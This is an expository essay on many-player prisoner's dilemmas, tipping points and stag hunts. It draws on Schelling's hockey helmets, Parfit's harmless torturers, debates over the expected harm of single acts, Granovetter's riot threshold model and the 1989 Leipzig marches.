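# Many-Player Prisoner's Dilemmas and Tipping Points in Conflict

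## What a many-player prisoner's dilemma is, and how a tipping point differs

In a many-player prisoner's dilemma, each participant does better by taking some action whatever the others do, yet everyone is worse off if all of them take it than if none do. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Researchers have applied it to overfishing, vaccination, arms races and, more recently, the race between companies developing powerful AI. It is easy to confuse with a tipping point, where each person's better choice depends on how many others have already taken the action. In both, a group can get stuck with a result that none of its members wants, but the way out is different.

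The economist Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) begins with National Hockey League players who didn't wear helmets. In 1969 an opponent's stick fractured the skull of Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins, and Newsweek looked into why players still refused helmets. Some were vain and some feared ridicule. Many believed that a helmet would make them less efficient and put them at a disadvantage. One player said it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't." He added that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. Green's teammate Don Awrey was so shaken by the injury that he promised to wear a helmet from then on, but Schelling noted that Boston television viewers could see he wasn't wearing one.

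By early 1971 about 20 players in the league, not counting goalkeepers, wore helmets by choice, according to Abramson's *Hockey No Game for Sissies*. Alan Eagleson, the director of the players' union, wanted to make helmets compulsory and expected most players to accept the rule, because then "nobody would be at a disadvantage". A 2005 Taipei Times column on Schelling's Nobel prize explained the reasoning. A player without a helmet may see and hear a little better, which helps his team win. Once the opponents take their helmets off too, neither team has an advantage and only the extra danger remains. The columnist also wrote that players almost always vote for a helmet rule in secret ballots, but cited no particular ballot.

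The league made helmets compulsory from the 1979–80 season, but anyone who had signed a first professional contract before 1 June 1979 could sign a waiver and play without one (Barry, 2019, *Helmet holdouts*). Many players kept that option. The league's list of exemptions, reproduced in Hockey Blog in Canada's *A No-Bucket List* (2015), ran to three pages and had 37 names from the New York Islanders alone. Ten years later only about ten players still played without a helmet, and the last of them, Craig MacTavish, retired in 1997.

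### From two players to many

In the standard two-player story, the police hold two suspects in separate rooms, and each can stay silent or confess. If both stay silent, each serves two years. If both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, the confessor serves one year and the other serves six. Whatever the other does, confessing shortens a suspect's own sentence by one year and lengthens the other's by four. So both confess and serve five years each, though they would have served only two if both had stayed silent.

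Here, staying silent is *holding back*, the restrained choice that helps the other player, and confessing is *going ahead*. Going ahead is each suspect's *dominant choice*: it leaves the suspect better off whatever the other does. Two confessions also form an *equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone, so the bad result is hard to leave. A suspect who switches to silence while the other still confesses serves six years instead of five.

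Schelling separated a choice's effect on the chooser's own payoff from its effect on everybody else's, which economists call an *externality*. A prisoner's dilemma arises when the two effects pull in opposite directions, whatever the other player chooses, and the externality is larger. In the suspects' case, the choice that takes one year off a suspect's own sentence adds four years to the other's.

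With three or more players, "the other" may mean one of the rest, some of them or all of them, so the definition has to cover what happens in between. Schelling proposed four conditions:

1. All the players face the same two choices, with the same payoffs.
2. Each has a dominant choice, and it is the same one for everybody: going ahead.
3. Whichever choice a player makes, that player is better off the more of the others hold back.
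4. There is some number *k*, greater than 1, such that *k* or more players who hold back do better than if everyone had gone ahead, even though the rest still go ahead. A group smaller than *k* does not.

The number *k* is the size of the smallest *viable coalition*. Its members gain by holding back together, but outsiders gain more because they benefit from that restraint without holding back themselves, and the members may resent them for it. If *k* equals the whole population, only an agreement that includes everyone is worth signing. Negotiators deal with the same quantity when they write a minimum number of members into a treaty.

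Schelling drew the conditions as a pair of curves. The horizontal axis gives the number of other players who hold back, from none at the left to all of them at the right, and the vertical axis gives one player's payoff. One curve shows the payoff from going ahead and the other the payoff from holding back. Both rise to the right, because everyone benefits from other people's restraint. The curve for going ahead is higher everywhere, because going ahead is dominant. If all players follow their own interest, nobody holds back, and each gets the payoff at the left end of the upper curve. Each would get more if everybody held back, which is the right end of the lower curve. A horizontal line drawn from the left end of the upper curve locates *k* at the point where the lower curve rises through it.

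The gap between the curves is the temptation to go ahead, and it can change as more people cooperate. For Schelling's whalers the gap widens, because the more of the fleet respects a quota, the more whales there are for a captain who ignores it. An agreement of this kind therefore comes under more strain as more people keep to it. When a group splits the cost of a lighthouse, the gap narrows, because each new contributor makes joining cheaper for the next.

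### A worked example with 100 players

In a game with 100 players, each player who goes ahead gains 1 and reduces every other player's payoff by 0.05. If all hold back, everyone gets 0. A player is always better off by 1 for going ahead, however many others do so, because the harm falls only on other people. But when all 100 go ahead, each gains 1, loses 99 × 0.05 = 4.95 because of the others, and ends at −3.95. Schelling's diagram shows these payoffs as two parallel straight lines that rise as more of the other players hold back. The line for going ahead runs from −3.95 to 1, and the line for holding back is exactly 1 below it, running from −4.95 to 0.

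Now suppose that a group of *c* players agrees to hold back while the rest go ahead. Each member gives up 1 and avoids a loss of 0.05 from each of the *c* − 1 other members. Members break even when 0.05 × (*c* − 1) = 1, which means a group of 21. Each of them still loses 79 × 0.05 = 3.95 because of the 79 outsiders, the same net loss as when everyone went ahead. Members first come out ahead when the group reaches 22, so *k* is 22.

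That gain is small. When 22 players hold back, each of them gets −3.90, while each of the 78 outsiders gets −2.85. Any member who goes ahead instead immediately gains 1. A coalition can therefore be viable, meaning that its members are better off with it than without it, and still be unstable.

Schelling pointed out that a coalition can also grow too large to attract the remaining players. Suppose 80 of the 100 players have irrevocably committed to holding back. If the other 20 formed their own bloc and held back too, each would give up 1 to avoid losing 19 × 0.05 = 0.95. They do better as they are, even though together they reduce each of the 80's payoff by 1. The large coalition could threaten to disband unless they join, but only if its commitment is revocable.

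The harm grows with the number of players even though each act stays the same:

| Players | Total harm to others from one act | Payoff to each if all go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 21 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 100 | 4.95 | −3.95 |
| 1,000 | 49.95 | −48.95 |

Since the person who acts always gains 1, the middle column is also the ratio of harm to gain. With 10 players there is no dilemma, because everyone is better off when everyone acts. With 1,000 players, each act does about fifty times as much harm as the actor gains, even though each player's private reasons for acting are the same as with 10.

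This result assumes that the harm to each person does not shrink as the group grows, which will not always be true. If one act did a fixed 5 units of damage, split among everyone else in the group, the ratio would be 5 at any group size.

The size of the coalition needed also depends on the case. In the example it stays at 22 whether there are 100 players or 1,000. The same is true of the lighthouse, because a fixed number of contributors can cover its cost however many other ships use the light. For whalers, the number outside the agreement matters, since enough unrestrained ships can strip the sea no matter how many others hold back. Schelling also imagined a harbour that clogs when more than 40 vessels use it at once. If 90 out of 100 shipowners agree to sail only a third of the time, they put out 30 vessels at a time, and the other ten owners bring the total to 40, which the harbour can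 handle. With 20 more owners, all 120 would have to take part.

It is also not always best for everybody to hold back. Schelling's example was smallpox vaccination, which carried a small risk for each person vaccinated, while the public gained most of the protection before everyone was vaccinated. If it is best for only two-thirds of people to take part, somebody must decide who is in the other third, and everyone would like to be in it. That is harder to organise than a rule that applies to everyone.

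### When the curves cross

In a version of the example with one change, a player still gains 1 by going ahead when nobody else holds back, but this gain shrinks by 0.02 for each other player who holds back. The gain reaches zero when 50 others hold back, which is where the payoff curves for the two choices cross. When more than 50 others hold back, a player loses by going ahead.

There are now two equilibria. If all 100 players go ahead, each gets −3.95 and nobody gains by stopping alone. If all hold back, each gets 0, and anyone who goes ahead alone loses 0.98. The *tipping point* between them is the number of players holding back at which the better individual choice flips. When 51 players hold back, those still going ahead do better to stop, but when only 50 do, those holding back do better to go ahead. If players can see what the others are doing and adjust, the group ends up with everyone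 going ahead or everyone holding back.

Schelling's example was the carrying of visible weapons. A person may want to be armed if everyone else is and prefer to go unarmed if they are not, and he asked in a footnote whether the same might be true of nations and nuclear weapons. If weapons are hidden, people cannot see how many others are armed, so they do not know which side of the tipping point the group is on. Carrying a hidden weapon also has different risks from carrying a visible one, so hiding weapons may change the payoffs, and the payoff curves may take the shape of a prisoner's dilemma. Schelling therefore thought that reliable weapons checks could help even where nobody could ban the weapons.

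Game theorists call this kind of game a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can bring down a stag only if enough of them stay at their posts. Each player prefers to hold back if enough others do, and to go ahead otherwise.

Schelling then argued, contrary to how most people learn the subject, that a prisoner's dilemma may be nothing more than a game with two equilibria and too few players. In the altered example, let *h* be the number of others who hold back, and let payoffs be measured relative to the result when all go ahead. Holding back then yields 0.05*h* − 1 and going ahead yields 0.03*h*, whatever the size of the population. With 100 players, *h* can exceed 50, the point at which the two payoffs are equal, so universal restraint is a second equilibrium. With only 40 players, *h* cannot exceed 39. All would gain 0.95 from universal restraint, but each could gain a further 0.22 by breaking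 it, so going ahead is dominant and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With 15 players, universal restraint leaves everyone 0.30 worse off than if all go ahead, so there is no collective problem to solve.

Schelling stated limits to this claim. The lines in the original example are parallel and never cross, so adding players would never create a second equilibrium there. Adding players also works only where the absolute number of people holding back matters. If the proportion matters instead, as it might with emergency equipment on ships, adding players stretches the whole diagram without creating a second equilibrium.

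Part of the dilemma remains even in the large group. Members of a coalition of 22 out of 100 are already better off than if everyone had gone ahead, but the coalition is well short of the tipping point, so each member would gain by leaving. Something has to keep them in until about 30 more have joined, after which they will stay without it.

Stopping the harm requires different remedies in the two games. In a stag hunt, the better outcome sustains itself once people expect it. Schelling thought that communication could be enough when everybody chooses once and at the same time, because nobody has a reason to choose wrongly once everyone recognises the right choice. A group already settled in the bad equilibrium needs an organised switch, as when a country changes the side of the road it drives on, but hardly any policing afterwards. In a prisoner's dilemma, assurance doesn't help, because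 a player who is certain that all the others will hold back still gains by going ahead. The remedy has to be coercion, an enforceable contract, a single decision on behalf of everyone, or some arrangement that makes each player's restraint conditional on the others' restraint.

Peña and Nöldeke (2023) define the boundaries between these games more exactly in *Cooperative Dilemmas with Binary Actions and Multiple Players*. They call an action cooperative if everyone does better when all take it than when none do, and if one player's switch to it never lowers another player's payoff and sometimes raises it. They then classify the game by what a player gains or loses by cooperating as the number of other cooperators rises. If the player never gains and sometimes loses, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If a loss turns into a gain, it is a stag hunt. If a gain turns into a loss, it is what they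 call a snowdrift game, in which some people cooperate and the rest leave the work to them.

Which of the three a group faces can depend on how benefits grow as more people contribute. In one of Peña and Nöldeke's families of games, each contributor bears a fixed cost and everyone enjoys the benefit. If no contribution benefits the contributor enough to cover its cost, the group is in a prisoner's dilemma. If each contribution adds more than the one before, so that late ones cover their cost but early ones do not, the group is in a stag hunt. Some games fit none of the three. For example, when a project needs a set number of contributors, more than one but fewer than all, a person has reason to contribute only if exactly one more is needed. Otherwise the project would either fail despite their contribution or succeed without it. Peña and Nöldeke proved that in all these games a stable outcome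 never has too much cooperation. It has too little, except where full cooperation is both stable and best for the group.

The tragedy of the commons, in which herders ruin a shared pasture by each grazing too many animals, is closely related to the many-player prisoner's dilemma but not identical to it. Peña and Nöldeke class a simple version as a snowdrift game, because herders no longer gain from using the pasture once it is crowded enough.

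Hockey helmets fit the prisoner's dilemma less neatly than their fame suggests. If skating bareheaded had been the dominant choice for everyone, nobody would have worn a helmet without a rule. Yet the number who did grew from about 20 in 1971 to roughly 70 percent of the league in 1978–79, going by Barry's figure for those who still went without. The league also tested this by accident when its governors made helmets optional again in August 1992, according to The StarPhoenix's *NHL keeps on punching* (1992). They hoped that fans would recognise bareheaded stars on television, according to Barry (2016) in *The NHL's five most memorable gimmicks from the 1990s*. Apart from five veterans who had never had to wear a helmet, only Greg Smyth of the Calgary Flames went without one in regular games. He put it back on after ten games by his own account, or three according to a newspaper. Brett Hull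 went without in an all-star game but refused to do so in the regular season because he thought it was too dangerous. The league restored the rule two seasons later.

In a true prisoner's dilemma, helmet use should have unravelled after the rule was repealed. It did not, which fits a stag hunt in which the rule had carried the players past a tipping point. The 1969 remark about "the other guys" also fits a stag hunt. But a change of taste would explain the continued use of helmets just as well. An official of Canadian amateur hockey told The StarPhoenix that children had to wear helmets from the age of six and felt them to be part of their equipment. People who grew up that way may prefer a helmet whatever anyone else does. Schelling had already noticed that a rule can alter the payoffs simply by existing. A helmet worn by choice may look timid, but nobody thinks a baseball player is timid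 for wearing one when his league will not let him bat without it. The repeal does not show which of these explanations is right, but it is evidence against the idea that going bareheaded was still dominant in 1992.

### How small choices do large harm

Harm out of proportion to any one choice can come about by three different routes, and the games above contain two of them.

Small harms can add up over many people. In the first worked example, nobody suffers more than 0.05 from any one act, which a victim might not notice, but the total harm is 4.95, nearly five times what the act was worth to the person who did it. This harm doesn't depend on a chain of events or on anyone responding to anyone else. Each act does the same amount of damage, whether it is the first or the hundredth.

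When crossing a threshold can set off a cascade, the harm from one act depends almost entirely on when it happens. Suppose 51 players are holding back in the altered example. If they continue, the others join them and everyone ends at 0. If one of them defects, the remaining 50 do better to follow, and everyone ends at −3.95. The defection makes no immediate difference to the defector, because the two choices have equal payoffs when exactly 50 others are holding back, but it leaves the group worse off by a total of 395. If 90 players had been holding back, the same defection would have had no lasting effect.

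People differ in how many others must be holding back before they will do the same. Schelling accounted for this by giving each player a *personal threshold* and asking how many would want to hold back if a given number already were. If the answer is larger than that number, more people join. If it is smaller, some drop out, which leads others to drop out as well. The outcome therefore depends on how thresholds are distributed across the population, and the sociologist Mark Granovetter later built a model of riots around that distribution.

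Reactions can also feed on each other. In both worked examples, each player chooses once whether to go ahead, but rivals who build weapons can always build more. Suppose each of two sides answers any addition by the other with nine-tenths as much. If one side adds 1 unit, the other adds 0.9, the first adds another 0.81, and so on, for a combined total of 10 units where one side had wanted 1. If each side matches the other's additions in full, the process never stops by itself. This kind of escalation needs only two players and no threshold, and each side can truthfully describe every step after the first as a response.

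## Parfit's harmless torturers and whether one small act matters

In the 100-player game, acts that each take only 0.05 from a victim add up to a large loss. Philosophers have long debated whether such an act can be wrong if none of its victims could notice it.

In 1975 Jonathan Glover illustrated the problem with a story in which 100 bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch. The next week they have qualms about doing it again, until they notice that each lunch consists of 100 beans and that nobody can taste the loss of one bean. So each bandit takes one bean from every plate. Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) quotes the passage in which they leave "pleased to have done no harm", though the villagers are as hungry as the week before. Glover answered with what he called the Principle of Divisibility, which Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) explains.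 When a harm is noticeable only above some size, each contribution counts as a fraction of the noticeable harm and not as zero. Under this rule, a bandit who takes a hundredth of a lunch from each of 100 villagers counts as having taken one whole lunch.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) described a case in which the harm to the victims is pain. In what he called the Bad Old Days, each of a thousand torturers has one victim and turns a switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. The victim cannot feel the difference that any one turn makes, but the thousand turns together cause severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. Every victim suffers as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

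The torturers' defence is that an act can be wrong because of its effects on other people only if somebody could notice those effects. Nobody can notice the effect of one press, so no press is wrong. Parfit took it as proof that this defence fails that it would also clear the torturers of the Bad Old Days, whose victims couldn't feel a single turn of the switch either.

Parfit offered two explanations of what the torturers do wrong. One is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, since people make small mistakes about their own experiences. On this view, each torturer adds a little to the pain of a thousand people, and the total is as large as the pain he used to inflict on one. Anyone who denies that pain can worsen unnoticed has to accept that no single step makes the pain worse, yet the last state is far worse than the first.

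The other explanation is that an act which harms nobody can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. Parfit preferred to rely on it because it is less controversial. He imagined a morning when the victims are already in natural pain about as bad as 500 turns would cause. Only one torturer turns up, and he presses the button once. If a press is wrong because of the pain it adds, this press is wrong too. Parfit was inclined to think so, but he knew many people who disagreed. Those people can still condemn the thousand torturers for the harm they do together.

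### Fishermen, soldiers and commuters

Parfit cared about imaginary torturers because he thought ordinary people often act like them. A soldier is safer running away, but more soldiers die if all run than if none do. A fisherman on an overfished sea does better by trying to catch more, though all do worse if everyone tries. A commuter who drives instead of taking the bus saves some time and might delay a thousand other people by two seconds each. Each delay is too short for anyone to complain about, but the delays add up to more than half an hour.

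These are many-player prisoner's dilemmas, which Parfit thought were far more common than the two-player kind. Two people usually meet again, so a selfish choice today may hurt the chooser later, which means it is no longer clearly the better choice. In a large group, one person's choice seldom changes what most of the others do.

Parfit called a theory directly "collectively self-defeating" if the aims it gives each person are certain to be achieved less well when everyone follows it successfully than when nobody does. The theory that each person should do what is best for himself is self-defeating in this way whenever people face such a dilemma. Taking more fish is the dominant choice for each selfish fisherman, so Parfit did not conclude that the fishermen reason badly. Teaching them to calculate their own interests more carefully would not save the fish.

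A political or a psychological solution would save people in a many-player dilemma. Political solutions change the situation, either by making the harmful choice impossible, as an inescapable tax does, or by attaching rewards and penalties that make restraint the better choice for each person. Psychological solutions change the people themselves; soldiers, for example, may come to prefer death to dishonour. Parfit put most weight on four moral motives that could work in any dilemma: being trustworthy, being reluctant to benefit from other people's restraint without sharing in it, doing only what one could rationally want everyone to do, and caring enough about others.

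The political solutions often depend on the moral ones. A law or a treaty benefits people whether or not they worked for it, so each may do better by leaving the work to others. Some people therefore have to be willing to do their share before a rule requires it. Parfit thought this problem was greatest where a ruling group opposes the solution, and that it was also serious between nations, which have no government above them.

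But concern for others will not restrain a fisherman who believes his own catch makes no difference. In Parfit's story of a lake, each fisherman who takes more gains a little but lowers the total catch by much more. The loss to any one of the others is trivial, and the fishermen believe that trivial effects do not matter morally. They therefore keep taking more without thinking it is wrong, and after a few seasons they cannot feed their children.

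### The expected harm of one act

On Parfit's lake, each extra catch does a little damage. In other cases, most acts do no damage and one does a great deal. For example, a fish population may recover fully from every catch until the total passes a certain point, and then collapse. That point is a *disaster threshold*, the total amount of harmful activity beyond which a shared loss occurs. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, called these triggering cases. Each fisherman can correctly say that his own extra fish almost certainly did not cause the collapse.

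Kagan replied by multiplying the size of the loss by the chance of causing it. If one of *N* acts will trigger a loss *H*, and each is equally likely to be that act, then each has an expected harm of *H*/*N*, which is also the average harm per act. If the acts also bring a total gain of *G*, each brings *G*/*N*. A single act therefore does more good than harm on average only if *G* is larger than *H*, which is also the test for all the acts together.

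His main example was a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time customers have bought 25. If 67 people buy a chicken, the butcher orders two crates, the same number as if 66 had. If exactly 75 buy, any one of them could have prevented the third order by not buying. A customer who has no idea how many others will buy has a 1 in 25 chance of adding 25 chickens to the order, so the expected effect of buying one is one chicken. The expected effect is the same for any crate size, because a larger crate is proportionally less likely to depend on any one customer.

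Parfit had used the same reasoning about voting. He put the chance that a voter in a large swing state would decide an American presidential election at about 1 in 100 million. Since there were then 200 million Americans, the expected benefit of a vote for the better candidate was twice what that candidate's victory would be worth to the average American. A voter who cares about everyone equally may well find that reason enough to go to the polls.

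### What buffers do to the calculation

The weak point is the assumption that every total is equally likely. In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, Budolfson (2018) imagined a seller, Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He will print 25,000 the next month only if he sells more than 18,000. One purchase could therefore cause 5,000 extra shirts, but only if exactly 18,000 other people buy one. For the expected effect to be one shirt, the chance of that would have to be 1 in 5,000. Budolfson argued that, given Richard's sales record, the chance is far smaller.

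To see how much smaller, suppose monthly sales follow a bell curve centred on 15,000 shirts and fall between 14,000 and 16,000 in about 95 percent of months. In the table, the jump stays at 5,000 shirts and only the trigger changes.

| Other buyers needed | Chance of exactly that many | Expected extra shirts from one purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 1 in 1,250 | 4 |
| 16,000 | 1 in 9,300 | 0.5 |
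| 17,000 | 1 in 3.7 million | 0.001 |
| 18,000 | 1 in 80 billion | 0.00000006 |

Richard's unsold shirts are a buffer that absorbs small changes in demand. If the trigger is where Budolfson put it, one purchase has almost no expected effect. But if the trigger is at the usual level of sales, one purchase does four times the harm that Kagan's average would imply.

Nefsky (2018), in *Consumer Choice and Collective Impact*, applied the objection to Tyson, which produced 40.9 million chickens a week in its 2013 financial year. If Tyson cut production only when monthly sales fell 5 percent below forecast, sales would have to fall short by about 8 million birds to trigger a cut. Sales usually land close to the forecast, so the chance that one customer triggers a cut is much less than 1 in 8 million. Tyson also would not have to cut production by the whole shortfall, since it could advertise or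 look for new buyers. An executive at a large agricultural company told Nefsky that the fashion for gluten-free food had shrunk the market by about 5 percent and that the company had not reduced its wheat production at all.

Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, replied that buffers move thresholds but don't remove them. A shopper who knows that a buffer exists, but not where it ends, has learned little about the chance of making a difference. Purchases also have slow effects, because a farmer who earns less this year has less to invest next year. And the expected effect need not be a whole chicken for the purchase to be wrong. If a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of 100 chicken dinners, an expected effect of a hundredth of a chicken is enough. Richard Yetter Chappell made a different reply in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020). If the people willing to change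 are too few to get through the buffer, their restraint is useless even when they all act together, so the group has no more reason to hold back than each member has.

Budolfson was right that the *H*/*N* estimate does not always hold, and Hedden conceded that no argument from first principles could show that it does. The estimate is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about how close the total is to the threshold. Someone who does know should use that knowledge, which can raise or lower the estimate. None of this affects a dilemma like the 100-player game, which has no threshold.

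### Cases with no trigger

Kagan's calculation works only if some act could make a noticeable difference. If every turn of the torturers' switches is imperceptible and only felt pain matters, the expected harm of each turn is zero. Kagan answered that a series of imperceptible changes cannot lead from no pain to pain. Asked "Are you in pain?", the victim would say no with all the switches off and yes with all thousand on. If no switch changed the answer, it would still be no at the end. At least one switch must therefore make a difference that the victim can feel, and any torturer may be the one who turned it.

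Nefsky had objected in 2011 that some harms have no exact starting point. There may be no particular fish whose removal ends a population's ability to replenish itself, just as there is no particular hair whose loss makes a man bald. A sudden change also does not show that the latest small step caused it. Nefsky imagined someone raising a voltage by a billionth of a volt at a time, with a meter that shows only whole kilovolts. Close to one kilovolt, the display may jump at any moment, and the cause is probably some disturbance in the machine or the room.

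Chappell answered both points in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013). Only the word "healthy" is vague. Around the point where people stop calling the fish population healthy, each fish removed, or every few, leaves it a little less able to recover. In the meter case, there was some lowest voltage at which the display would have jumped, given the disturbance that occurred. One of the small increases, not necessarily the last, took the voltage to that level.

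Hedden thought that Kagan's argument was flawed but that there was a better one. If each outcome in a series is exactly as good as the one before, the last must be exactly as good as the first. So a series that ends worse than it began must contain at least one step between outcomes that are not equally good. This does not prove that any single step makes things worse, because two outcomes may be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal, as some people would say of two very different careers. Hedden argued that the harmful act is still wrong on one attractive theory of how to choose between such outcomes. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, judged that Nefsky had found serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument but had not shown Kagan's conclusion to be false.

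Nefsky does not want to excuse the torturers. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023) argues that a solution must first explain how one person's act can help to bring about the result, and that other moral reasons can then build on that explanation. It is not enough to say that refusing to buy a chicken expresses concern for animals. Nefsky gives the example of Ben, a diner who cares about animals and orders chicken only because he has good reason to believe that his order will not hurt any. His order expresses contempt for them only if there is already some other reason not to place it.

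### "If I do not, someone else will"

People sometimes use this excuse to mean only that others will go ahead too. In the 100-player game, that is no excuse. Even if the other 99 go ahead, the last player lowers their combined payoff by 4.95 by joining in.

The excuse has more force when someone else would do the same harm instead. If a fishing fleet has a fixed quota and other boats will take whatever one boat leaves, a captain who stays in harbour saves no fish. But the excuse is complete only if the substitute is certain. If there is a 90 percent chance that another person would do an act that causes 4.95 of harm, holding back still prevents about 0.5 on average.

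Suppose that a rescuer can save either one person's life or another person's arm, and knows that someone else will save the life if he does not. Parfit held that he should save the arm, because what counts is the difference he makes. Parfit applied the same reasoning to harm. Kagan agreed in the case of a shopper who knows for certain that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day. One more purchase will not change the butcher's order, so Kagan saw no objection to it based on its results.

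The act may still be wrong. In another of Parfit's cases, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each shooter can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If that were enough to excuse them, neither would have done wrong, even though together they killed him. Parfit held both responsible because they belong to the smallest group that could have prevented the death by acting differently.

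Parfit contrasted this with a case in which one person has poisoned a man, who will die painfully within minutes. A second person can save somebody else's life, but only by doing something that will kill the dying man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thought the second person should do it. Only the poisoner could have prevented the man's death by acting differently, so he alone is responsible.

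A captain's excuse depends on other captains being ready to take the fish, just as each gunman's excuse depends on the other's shot. An agreement that also bound those other captains would remove the captain's excuse. Parfit thought that someone who has made the best choice available to him alone may still not have done what he ought. In Parfit's view, he should also ask whether he belongs to a group that could do better together, and if he could persuade the others to act, he ought to persuade them.

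## Riots, protests and mass violence that grow as people join

A fisherman on Parfit's lake gains by taking more fish, no matter how many others do the same. Joining a riot is different because the risk depends on the size of the crowd. The police will probably catch someone who breaks a window alone, but they can arrest only a few members of a crowd of hundreds. As in a stag hunt, the better choice therefore changes as more people join, at a different point for each person.

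### Granovetter's threshold model

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) worked out how large a riot becomes when people differ in how many others must take part before they join. A person's threshold is the number or share of others taking part at which the benefits of joining begin to exceed the drawbacks. Granovetter called people with a threshold of 0 instigators, because they will riot even if nobody else does. People who would never riot have a threshold of 100 percent.

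Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0, the instigator, breaks a window. One rioter is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the instigator still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends with one rioter. Granovetter imagined the newspapers blaming a crowd of radicals in the first case and a "demented troublemaker" in the second, though 99 of the 100 people are the same.

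The same reasoning works for any mixture of thresholds. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of the crowd whose thresholds are *x* or lower. If a share *r* is rioting now, the share rioting a moment later is *F*(*r*). When 60 percent are rioting and 70 percent have thresholds of 60 percent or lower, another 10 percent of the crowd joins. The riot stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*, because everyone whose threshold has been met is already taking part.

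Granovetter also tried a bell curve of thresholds with an average of 25 in a crowd of 100. If the thresholds are close together, hardly anyone has a very low one and the riot stays small. As the thresholds spread out, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six. When their standard deviation, a measure of that spread, passes roughly 12.2, the number of rioters jumps to nearly 100. The table shows two such crowds round by round, calculated with his formula.

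| Round | Rioters if the standard deviation is 12 | Rioters if it is 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 8 | 4 | 16 |
| 10 | 4 | 45 |
| 12 | 4 | 100 |

The average person is equally reluctant to riot in both crowds. In the crowd that ends up rioting, only ten people have joined by the sixth round, so an observer might reasonably expect the trouble to die down. By the same formula, one outsider who rioted regardless of the others would be enough to set off all 100 people in the calmer crowd.

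A person whose threshold is reached will act, but may not like the result. Granovetter cited the sociologist David Matza's interviews with delinquent boys. Most did not think it right to commit crimes and did not particularly want to, but none could admit this without losing status. Once a few boys stole a car, the others went along.

Heal and Kunreuther's *Social Reinforcement* (2007) gives an example in which one person can trap everyone else in this way. Ten players each choose whether to stay in an arrangement or leave it. A player who stays gets 1 for every other player who stays. Player 1 gets 0.91 for leaving, player 2 gets twice that, and so on up to 9.1 for player 10. While everyone stays, each player gets 9, so only player 10 gains by leaving. After player 10 leaves, player 9 gets 8 by staying and 8.19 by leaving, so player 9 leaves too. Player 8 then leaves for the same reason,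 and the rest follow one at a time. Player 10 ends up with 0.1 more than at the start, and the other nine lose about 40 in total.

That loss is about 400 times the gain that caused it. But the game is not a prisoner's dilemma, because leaving is not a dominant choice for nine of the ten players, who would all have stayed if player 10 had stayed.

### Leipzig in autumn 1989

Peaceful crowds can also grow in this way. In June 1953, half a million East Germans took part in a revolt, which the government put down by force. According to Lohmann's *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997), there were no more mass demonstrations until 1989. In the meantime, a small congregation in Leipzig had begun meeting at St Nicholas' Church every Monday to pray for peace.

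On 4 September 1989, about 1,200 people gathered at the church, some with banners calling for an open country, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*. Three weeks later, about 5,000 people marched along the city's ring road. The police did not intervene, which Museum in der Runden Ecke's *September 25, 1989* attributes to surprise. The following Monday there were up to 20,000 people, the museum reports in *October 2, 1989*.

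The next march, on 9 October, was the most dangerous. The authorities expected violence and brought in massive security forces. About 70,000 people came anyway and stayed peaceful, and local leaders chose not to use force. It is unclear whether there was a special order to shoot that day, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Triumph of Nonviolence in Leipzig (October 9, 1989)*. But a secret order on "riots" that East German leader Erich Honecker had issued in September was still in force.

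About 250,000 people marched two weeks later, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Montagsdemonstration in Leipzig (23. Oktober 1989)*. The largest crowd, on 6 November, exceeded 300,000, and the Berlin Wall fell a few days afterwards.

These figures seem to fit a threshold model. People who would not march with 5,000 others might march with 20,000, and the weekly timetable let them see the size of one crowd before deciding whether to join the next. But the thresholds probably also fell after the security forces held back on 9 October, because that made marching less frightening at any given crowd size.

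In April 1989, a few months before the marches, the economist Timur Kuran published *Sparks and prairie fires*, a theory of how a government that seems secure can suddenly lose its support. Kuran (1989) distinguished between the opinion people hold privately and the one they express in public. In his model, people weigh the rewards and punishments for what they say against the discomfort of hiding what they think. They ignore their own effect on who governs, because it is negligible. Those who hate the government most speak out first. Supporting the opposition becomes more rewarding as it grows, so each of them makes it a little easier for someone less determined to speak out too.

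Before public opposition grows, nearly everyone may appear loyal. A discontented citizen sees only how others behave in public and cannot tell how many of them are also pretending to be loyal. A small event that makes the opposition look slightly larger can then expose widespread opposition that already existed.

Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, put more weight on what people learned about the government. She studied 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991, which came in five cycles. In her account, turnout made public some of what individual citizens knew about how bad the regime was. A large crowd was evidence that many people had bad experiences with the regime, which could not survive once this was widely known. The later demonstrations shrank because there was less left to reveal.

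Attendance figures cannot show which of the two accounts is right, because both predict that a large crowd will lead to a larger one. The later decline fits Lohmann's theory, but people may also have stopped marching because they had got most of what they wanted. To tell the theories apart, researchers would need to know what individual marchers believed each week about the government, their neighbours and the risk of arrest.

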